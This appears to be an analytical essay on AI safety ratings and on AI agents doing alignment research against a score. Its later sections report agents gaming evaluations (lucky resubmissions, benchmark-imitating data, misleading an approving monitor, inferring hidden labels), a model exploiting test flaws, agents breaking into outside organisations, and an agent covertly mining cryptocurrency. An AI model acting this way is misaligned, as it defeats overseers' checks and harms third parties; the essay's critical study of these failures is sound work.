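| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 | C |
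| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades depend on how the institute rounds, and it appears to round down. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise Anthropic's 2.66 from a C+ (2.3) to a B− (2.7), xAI's 0.65 from an F to a D− (0.7), and OpenAI's grade from a C to a C+. eWeek's headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), was true only because Anthropic scored 0.04 of a point below a B−. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

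The institute keeps individual marks confidential, so nobody outside it can tell how much the reviewers agreed. This matters more here than in a large grant programme, because a company's mark in a domain may average only a few opinions.

Comparisons over time are also ambiguous. Six of the seven companies graded in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) scored higher a year later. Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01 and Anthropic from 2.64 to 2.66, while xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Since the December 2025 edition, however, four companies' letter grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. The reviewers thought the industry was going backwards in several respects, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development on their own if they approached certain danger levels. One reviewer wrote that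 Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, because most of its competitors had a weaker one or none.

### What different weights would change

The institute weights the six domains equally, but someone who cares mostly about extreme risks, or mostly about present harm, might weight them differently. The institute doesn't publish exact averages for each domain, so the next table uses the letter grades to check roughly how other weights would change the ranking. It converts each letter to its numerical value, which slightly understates most scores, and shows each company's rank with its score in brackets.

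| Company | Published rank | Equal weights | Half the weight on current harms | Half the weight on safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4 | 4 (1.05) | 6 (0.91) | 4 (1.31) |
| Z.ai | 5 | 6 (0.57) | 5 (1.02) | 7 (0.62) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 5 (0.68) | 4 (1.09) | 5 (0.69) |
| xAI | 7 | 7 (0.45) | 8 (0.27) | 6 (0.67) |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 (0.23) | 7 (0.42) | 8 (0.14) |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 (0.12) | 9 (0.07) | 9 (0.07) |

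The table leaves out the top three because no choice of weights could bring another company into that group. Google DeepMind, in third place, has a better grade in every domain than any of the six companies below it. Putting half the weight on existential safety gives the same order as equal weights, since all six companies in the table failed that domain.

The middle of the ranking is less stable. Meta has a poor record on children's safety, and Alibaba Cloud overtakes it once current harms make up about 39% of the total. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart in the published scores, and two of the ten information-sharing indicators could easily account for that gap. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, promoted by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly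 agree it can be done safely. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on one of them would add 4/60, or about 0.07, to a company's overall score.

### How far rival raters diverge

Weights may be the least of the problem. Investors have spent years using ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six of the main providers. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

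- Scope, meaning that one rater includes a subject such as lobbying and another leaves it out, explained 38%.
- Measurement, meaning that raters judge the same subject by different evidence, explained 56%.
- Weight, meaning that raters disagree about the importance of each subject, explained 6%.

They also found that a rater's general opinion of a company seemed to influence its marks on specific subjects. The safety index could have the same problem, because a reviewer may grade one company in several domains.

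Raters can grade an AI company's protection of whistleblowers differently depending on what they measure. The institute's reviewers thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. A rater that read only policies would give Meta a fairly good mark, while one that counted only reported attempts to silence staff would give it a bad one.

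The closest rival to the index comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' published plans for managing risk. *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, a summer 2025 newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, covered both sets of results. The SaferAI figures below are from TIME magazine's July 2025 report.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
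|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 20% |
| xAI | 1.23 | 18% |
| Meta | 1.06 | 22% |

Both rankings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but Meta came last of the five in one and third in the other. The rank correlation is 0.7, but two random rankings of five companies would agree at least this well about 12% of the time.

Much of the difference is probably due to scope. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google scored comparatively low, despite some good safety research, because its policies contained few firm commitments. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for research, outside testing and openness as well as written plans. But in 2026 its reviewers still placed Google DeepMind above Meta when they graded frameworks alone using SaferAI's list of indicators. They may have measured frameworks differently from SaferAI,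 or Google may have improved its framework in the meantime.

These raters also partly depend on one another. The institute borrows both indicators and evidence from SaferAI. To assess companies' safety research, it draws on AI Lab Watch, a site by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that was last updated in September 2025. If AI Lab Watch missed an important line of research, the index could easily miss it too, and the two would appear to confirm each other.

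Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published in December, introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one that checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. Unlike the institute's index, it rates only models and doesn't cover how their makers treat whistleblowers or lobby governments, so a company could do well on it and badly on the institute's without either index being wrong. Alibaba Cloud came close to this in the 2026 grades, when reviewers called its benchmark results stronger than expected but gave it a D− overall.

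### Who uses the grades

Journalists pay attention to the grades. *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters were among the outlets that covered the December 2025 edition, according to the Future of Life Institute's website. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) called it a report card that companies wouldn't want to stick on the fridge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the next edition as evidence that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

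Press coverage also introduces errors. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story carried by NDTV, placed DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, reversing their actual ranks. A photo caption in The Independent described the researchers as rating chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but the index grades companies. eWeek was more careful and warned that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model works in practice.

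There is much less evidence that anyone makes decisions on the basis of a grade.

| Possible user | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Investors | Jain (2025) reported the grades on Stocktwits, a site for investors. This shows that investors could read about them, but no trades or funding decisions are known to have followed. |
| Corporate buyers | eWeek connected the grades to how businesses oversee their AI suppliers. This is advice, and no buyer has publicly set a minimum grade. |
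| Job applicants | A low grade might discourage safety researchers, who can often choose between employers, but nobody appears to have measured this. |
| Insurers | An insurer could charge companies with poor grades more. No such policy is publicly known, and insurers would first need evidence that grades predict losses. |

The Stocktwits story seems to have used an outdated edition. It appeared in December 2025 but gave OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, their grades from that July. Both had since gone up. Investors probably weren't relying on these grades, or someone would have complained.

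Companies pay the index some attention, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey. It's harder to show that a grade has changed what a company does. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks before the latest edition, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching, and a legal duty is a stronger reason to act than the hope of a better grade.

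### Raising a grade without becoming safer

On its website, the Future of Life Institute advises each company on how to improve its scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice would be hard to follow without real change, such as the recommendation that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers. Other advice mostly calls for a document. For example, the institute advises DeepSeek to publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy.

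Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Two cover the company's policy (whether it's public and how good it is), and one covers how the company has treated people who speak up. If reviewers weight the indicators equally, a company with no policy could publish an excellent one, move from F to A on the two policy indicators, and raise its governance mark by 2 points. Its overall score would rise by 0.33, more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the company then punished someone for using the policy, its score would fall only if people outside the company found out, and even a drop from A to F for conduct would undo only half of the gain.

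The reviewers do try to check whether companies follow their policies, and they noted that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match theirs. But they can compare a policy only with cases that become public. When a company had no reported cases, some reviewers saw nothing to assess, while others gave weight to the absence of complaints.

The survey raises a similar problem. Anthropic and Meta replied that most of the specific measures in their safety frameworks were fully in operation, whereas the evidence sheets list OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as still in progress. Meta may be further along than Google DeepMind, or it may have rated itself more generously. The institute says it can't verify such claims and has to assume that official reports are true. This is a serious limitation because leading companies are disclosing less and independent tests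 don't always confirm what developers report, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

A company can also lose marks for being honest. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It said that outsiders had finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use", and reviewers criticised it for leaving that period largely unexamined. Competitors that did the same or worse without disclosing it avoided this criticism. OpenAI also answered that it had no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. On the evidence sheets for xAI and Mistral, staff recorded only that they had found no information.

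Companies still benefit overall from disclosing information. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and OpenAI came first in risk assessment despite its admission. An A for openness raises the overall grade as much as an A for anything else in the same position. But a company that already discloses a good deal has little reason to volunteer the one fact that would make it look bad. Reviewers could weaken the incentive to withhold such facts by assuming the worst plausible answer to any question a company leaves unanswered. They would then sometimes punish a company for a failing it didn't have, but the company could correct the mistake by answering.

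### What the companies say

Mistral told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he was very disappointed that a European company had come last, and that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a reply.

Mistral's objection to some of the indicators is reasonable. One measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company can't really prevent once users can download the whole model. A rater could reply that this is a risk of open models and should lower the grade. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had neither. Z.ai, which also releases open models, came fifth.

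Google DeepMind objected more broadly in 2025, when a spokesperson told *The Guardian* that the ratings didn't account for all its safety work. The institute largely concedes this, acknowledging that companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that the ratings may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. The Future of Life Institute press release *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) had already attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to limited disclosure.

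Chinese companies could object that government rules in China do some of what voluntary commitments do in the United States. The institute tries to allow for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain. One of the institute's own reviewers also called the current-harms domain an incomplete picture of present harm, because benchmarks miss effects such as psychosis among users and damage to education.

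### The grades and the agent incidents of 2026

A good safety grade should mean a lower chance of a serious accident. The agent incidents that drew attention in 2026 involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which the July index ranked as the top four. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face about five weeks after the reviewers received their evidence. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. Some of these tests took place as early as April, so the reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade without knowing about break-ins that had already happened.

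The written comments hold up better than the ranking. Reviewers had warned that companies did too little to examine the risks of using new models internally, and recommended that OpenAI assess those risks before broad internal use. They also gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, the domain that includes monitoring and controlling a company's own models. But because every company did badly in that domain, a buyer or an insurer can't use those grades to judge which company is most likely to have the next incident.

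Higher grades appear to go with more incidents in this comparison. A likely reason is that the leading companies run more capable agents, test them more and reveal more of what goes wrong. Suppose one company runs 10,000 agent trials, one in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, and the public learns of 90% of the failures. Another runs 1,000 trials, five in 1,000 go seriously wrong, and the public learns of 10%. On average, the first company will have nine known incidents and the second will have 0.5. The first company's agents will look 18 times as dangerous, though each of its trials is only a fifth as likely to go wrong.

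Public grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. During training, one of Alibaba's agents probed internal networks and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. This is public because Alibaba's researchers described it in a paper, and the index's reviewers gave the company credit for handling it properly. Still, a company that found the same behaviour and didn't report it would have a cleaner record.

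Even if every AI company disclosed everything, there would be too few companies to test the grades well. With nine companies, the rank correlation between grades and accident rates would have to be about 0.7, positive or negative, to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon could compare ESG ratings across hundreds of firms. A rater of AI companies could learn more by asking each reviewer for the probability that a given company will have a particular kind of incident in the next year, per million hours of agent use. Auditors with equal access to every company would then count the incidents.

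## AI systems that do safety research against a score

A team of AI agents doing research to raise a numerical score can test a new method about every 20 minutes, while an AI company gets a new safety grade once or twice a year. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which agents tried 1,601 methods of correcting misbehaviour in small language models. The Alignment Project, by comparison, funded 60 projects.

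When an AI system makes this many attempts, its best score is a much less reliable measure than the best score in a grant round, partly because of luck. If all the methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of four scores will on average be about 3 points too high, and the best of 150 about 8.

Flaws in the test are a bigger problem. Suppose one attempt in 200 finds a loophole that scores higher than any honest method. If 60 grantees make one attempt each, the chance that at least one finds it is 26%. With 1,600 attempts, the chance is over 99.9%. A grantmaker might notice that the winning project looked odd, but an automatic leaderboard would put it first, and other agents would build on it.

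A company can also use the score to allocate computing power, giving more chips to whichever method is leading. Agents already converge on similar methods without this. In the August experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, as did 95% of those for reducing power seeking. This is efficient if the technique is the best one available, but if the score slightly favours the wrong technique, nearly all the computing power will go to it.

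### Ten failures and how the agents worked on them

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks. They also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | What the hidden test used |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | A new dataset with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar kind of jailbreak |
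| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in its data | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for a needless advantage | Different text-adventure games |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries against sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
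| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Choices between points and ethics in a game |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

The agents' score began with the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark:

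share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

On one hallucination benchmark, for example, the untrained model scored 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.70 would close 0.123/0.423, or 29%, of the gap to a score of 1. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 0% would score zero, while one that closed 20%, 25% and 30% would score about 25%. With an ordinary average, the first method would have scored higher, by 40% to 25%.

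The procedure for each failure was as follows.

1. Four AI agents surveyed published research and wrote instructions for reproducing useful methods.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the scores so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. One AI monitor checked the code for banned data, such as benchmark questions or text from a stronger model. Another checked that the code matched the paper.
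4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scored the new model, and the agent posted the result for the other four to see.

The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The experiment therefore compared a fixed model before and after each method was applied, which is the comparison a research funder needs.

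### The comparison with 28 researchers

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write each proposal, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, although the paper gives 82% for the agents' best method.

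Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. The scoring also made it harder to succeed without revising, because a proposal that improved every benchmark but one would score zero, and its author would never find out which benchmark it had failed to improve. Researchers at leading companies might also have had better ideas, along with more time and stronger incentives to develop them.

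The deception proposals suggest that revision mattered a lot. The best human idea and the best agent method had the same core, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, and differed mainly in refinements. A fairer trial would let the researchers use the evaluator for as long as the agents did.

Agents might still be better value than human researchers. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours. Both also need computing power for training. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, though all the agents could read the same survey of human research.

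### What carried over to other tests

The method at the top of each leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Another check used Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

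A higher score did not always mean a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. A lower Petri rating means a safer model.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

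Almost all of the improvement came from moving from the bottom to the middle. The worst deception method listed had a positive score on the benchmarks but made the model more deceptive in the audit. With only four methods per failure, it is unclear whether progress stops in the middle or just slows. Even so, a funder who paid by the point would have spent a lot on gains near the top that hardly showed up in Petri.

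Using several benchmarks made a large difference. When agents worked on a single prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their average changes on the benchmarks they hadn't seen were also close to zero. On HarmBench, methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while methods that passed a check on refusals closed 28.6%. In the most extreme case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

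The same trade-off appeared in a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, where 12 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. The best model to pass every check scored 21.6, while the best rejected model scored 48.0. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The model that scored 48.0 still rated low for excessive refusal, averaging 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.01 before training. Someone had to set the limit on excessive refusal, and a looser one could have more than doubled the winning score.

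The check on general ability was weaker and could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, though each fall was within its margin of error. If the methods had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results section of the first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said the methods preserved general capability. The revised version says "largely preserves", and its title omits "Reliably".

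### Attempts to raise the score improperly

Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to search the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the monitor that approved methods. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

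The 2.4% figure includes only detected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases, so it might share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent could do more damage with fewer attempts.

An earlier experiment had more trouble with manipulation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced it in April, a month after Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had described another agent for reducing measured safety failures. The April experiment concerned a version of scalable oversight in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

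PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best score − weak teacher's score).

The best score is what the strong student achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% with the teacher's help and would score 80% with correct answers, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents could devise new methods while the people were tuning other researchers' methods, so the scores don't compare how inventive the two groups were. Giving the agents different starting directions helped here, unlike in the August study.

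The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some selected lucky runs, found patterns in the data that revealed the answers, or used the feedback to infer hidden labels. On coding problems, they found a way to check answers without using the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests resistant to such tricks but hadn't predicted any of these. Limiting submissions suppressed the manipulation only when agents were allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, which would also have slowed honest research.

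The agents' best method also worked on new datasets in mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough. A PGR near 1 on small models was not enough to predict a useful improvement in a commercial one.

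### Good engineering, rejected papers

All of these agents had a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers, with no score to improve. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data that differ from its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the August study, and had six days and $3,000 of model fees for each paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

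They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had completed all the engineering. They had reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments, run hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. A funder who scored any of this work would have rated both projects highly. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look stronger, so an audit for cheating would have found little wrong.

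A score would not have shown the agents' poor judgement about which evidence mattered. They began with ideas that the original authors found reasonable, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One reviewer wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. In the project on tables, a benchmark could have scored the agent's method for detecting changes in data. But if the agent had built that benchmark from its own artificial changes, the objection to the paper would also have applied to a good score.

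Scores from AI reviewers would not have settled whether the work deserved acceptance. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but its usual rating of "Weak Reject" was too generous. It identified many of the same faults as the human experts but mixed the fatal ones in with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, so a funder who paid based on AI reviews could have reached the opposite verdict by choosing that tool.

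Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they were already known for thinking it unlikely that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had similar problems. The results also differ from those of the August study partly because writing an original paper for a leading conference is harder than improving a small model's benchmark scores.

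### One model, three measurements

GPT-5.6 Sol is another example of how much a result can depend on the treatment of cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI agent runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

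METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test to get information about the expected answer. The estimate varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
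| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose a model tries a task ten times, succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure (METR's usual rule), 57% (four out of seven) if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model falls short of the 50% standard on this task under METR's usual rule, but meets it under either alternative.

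Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for a task it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules. A company paid for a longer time horizon could therefore gain by training its model either not to cheat or to cheat less visibly. A funder should choose the rule before testing begins, publish the result under all three, and report the rate of detected cheating separately. According to METR, the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the funder would need to set that in advance too.

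### Safeguards and their costs

Hidden tests are the most obvious protection, but they become less independent as researchers use them to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used each hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so they relied on Petri for an independent check of that method. In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Petri was now the agent's target, so an independent check would have required a different test.

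A hidden test also has to differ enough from the visible ones. Wen and colleagues found that some shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on questions they had set aside as harder or different. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets, which somebody has to build and keep secret. Chen and colleagues required each hidden test to test the same mechanism as the visible ones, so their results don't show whether a model trained not to lie under pressure would also refuse an instruction to lie.

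Adding measures makes it harder to exploit any one of them, but every method then takes longer to test. Covering ten failures with three to five benchmarks each would require 30 to 50 evaluations per method. Chen and colleagues avoided this in their longer runs by using a single Petri audit, which was faster but made the results depend heavily on one auditor and judge. People also had to inspect about 25 questions and 25 answers for every benchmark before the agents could use it.

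Expert review can catch the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found, but it is slow. If checking a method took three days, checking all 1,601 would take about 4,800 days, or a year's work for 22 people. Checking only the ten reported methods would take 30 days. An auditor could also read a random sample, but if 2.4% of attempts involve cheating, a sample of 50 has only a 70% chance of including a cheat. Auditors would do better to examine every winning method closely, use AI monitors for the rest, and plant a few known cheats to find out how many the monitors miss.

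Testing whether a method transfers to new models is the most expensive check, because it requires repeating the training at a larger scale. In the 32-billion-parameter run, each of 12 agents had eight GPUs for a week. That is about 16,000 GPU-hours in total, which would cost $32,000 to $48,000 at $2 to $3 an hour. A funder could save money by letting agents search on small models, then paying for a few large tests and making part of the reward depend on the results. This could miss methods that work only on large models, and the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that many methods that win at small scale might not qualify for that part of the reward.

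### Safety problems without a usable score

None of these safeguards helps when nobody can write a meaningful test. Wen and colleagues could calculate PGR because they knew the correct answers and had hidden them from the agents. People supervising a system that knows more than they do won't have those answers, so although the experiment can identify promising methods, nobody can calculate PGR in the situation it imitates. Eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of ARC's contest, has the same difficulty.

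Rare failures are also hard to score because they seldom appear in small tests. The August benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each, so a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would have about a 0.02% chance of appearing in one. Other failures might appear only after an agent has worked for several days. If each test took two days, a team of five agents could complete five attempts in the time that allowed about 150 in the August study. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict which failures will emerge and which experiments are worth running, but those predictions would be another proxy to check.

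Agents can still work on such problems if people or other AI systems judge the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that this could produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. They argue that this could happen even if the agents don't sabotage anything. A company that wrongly believes its researchers have found a solution may go ahead with a model that it could otherwise have delayed.
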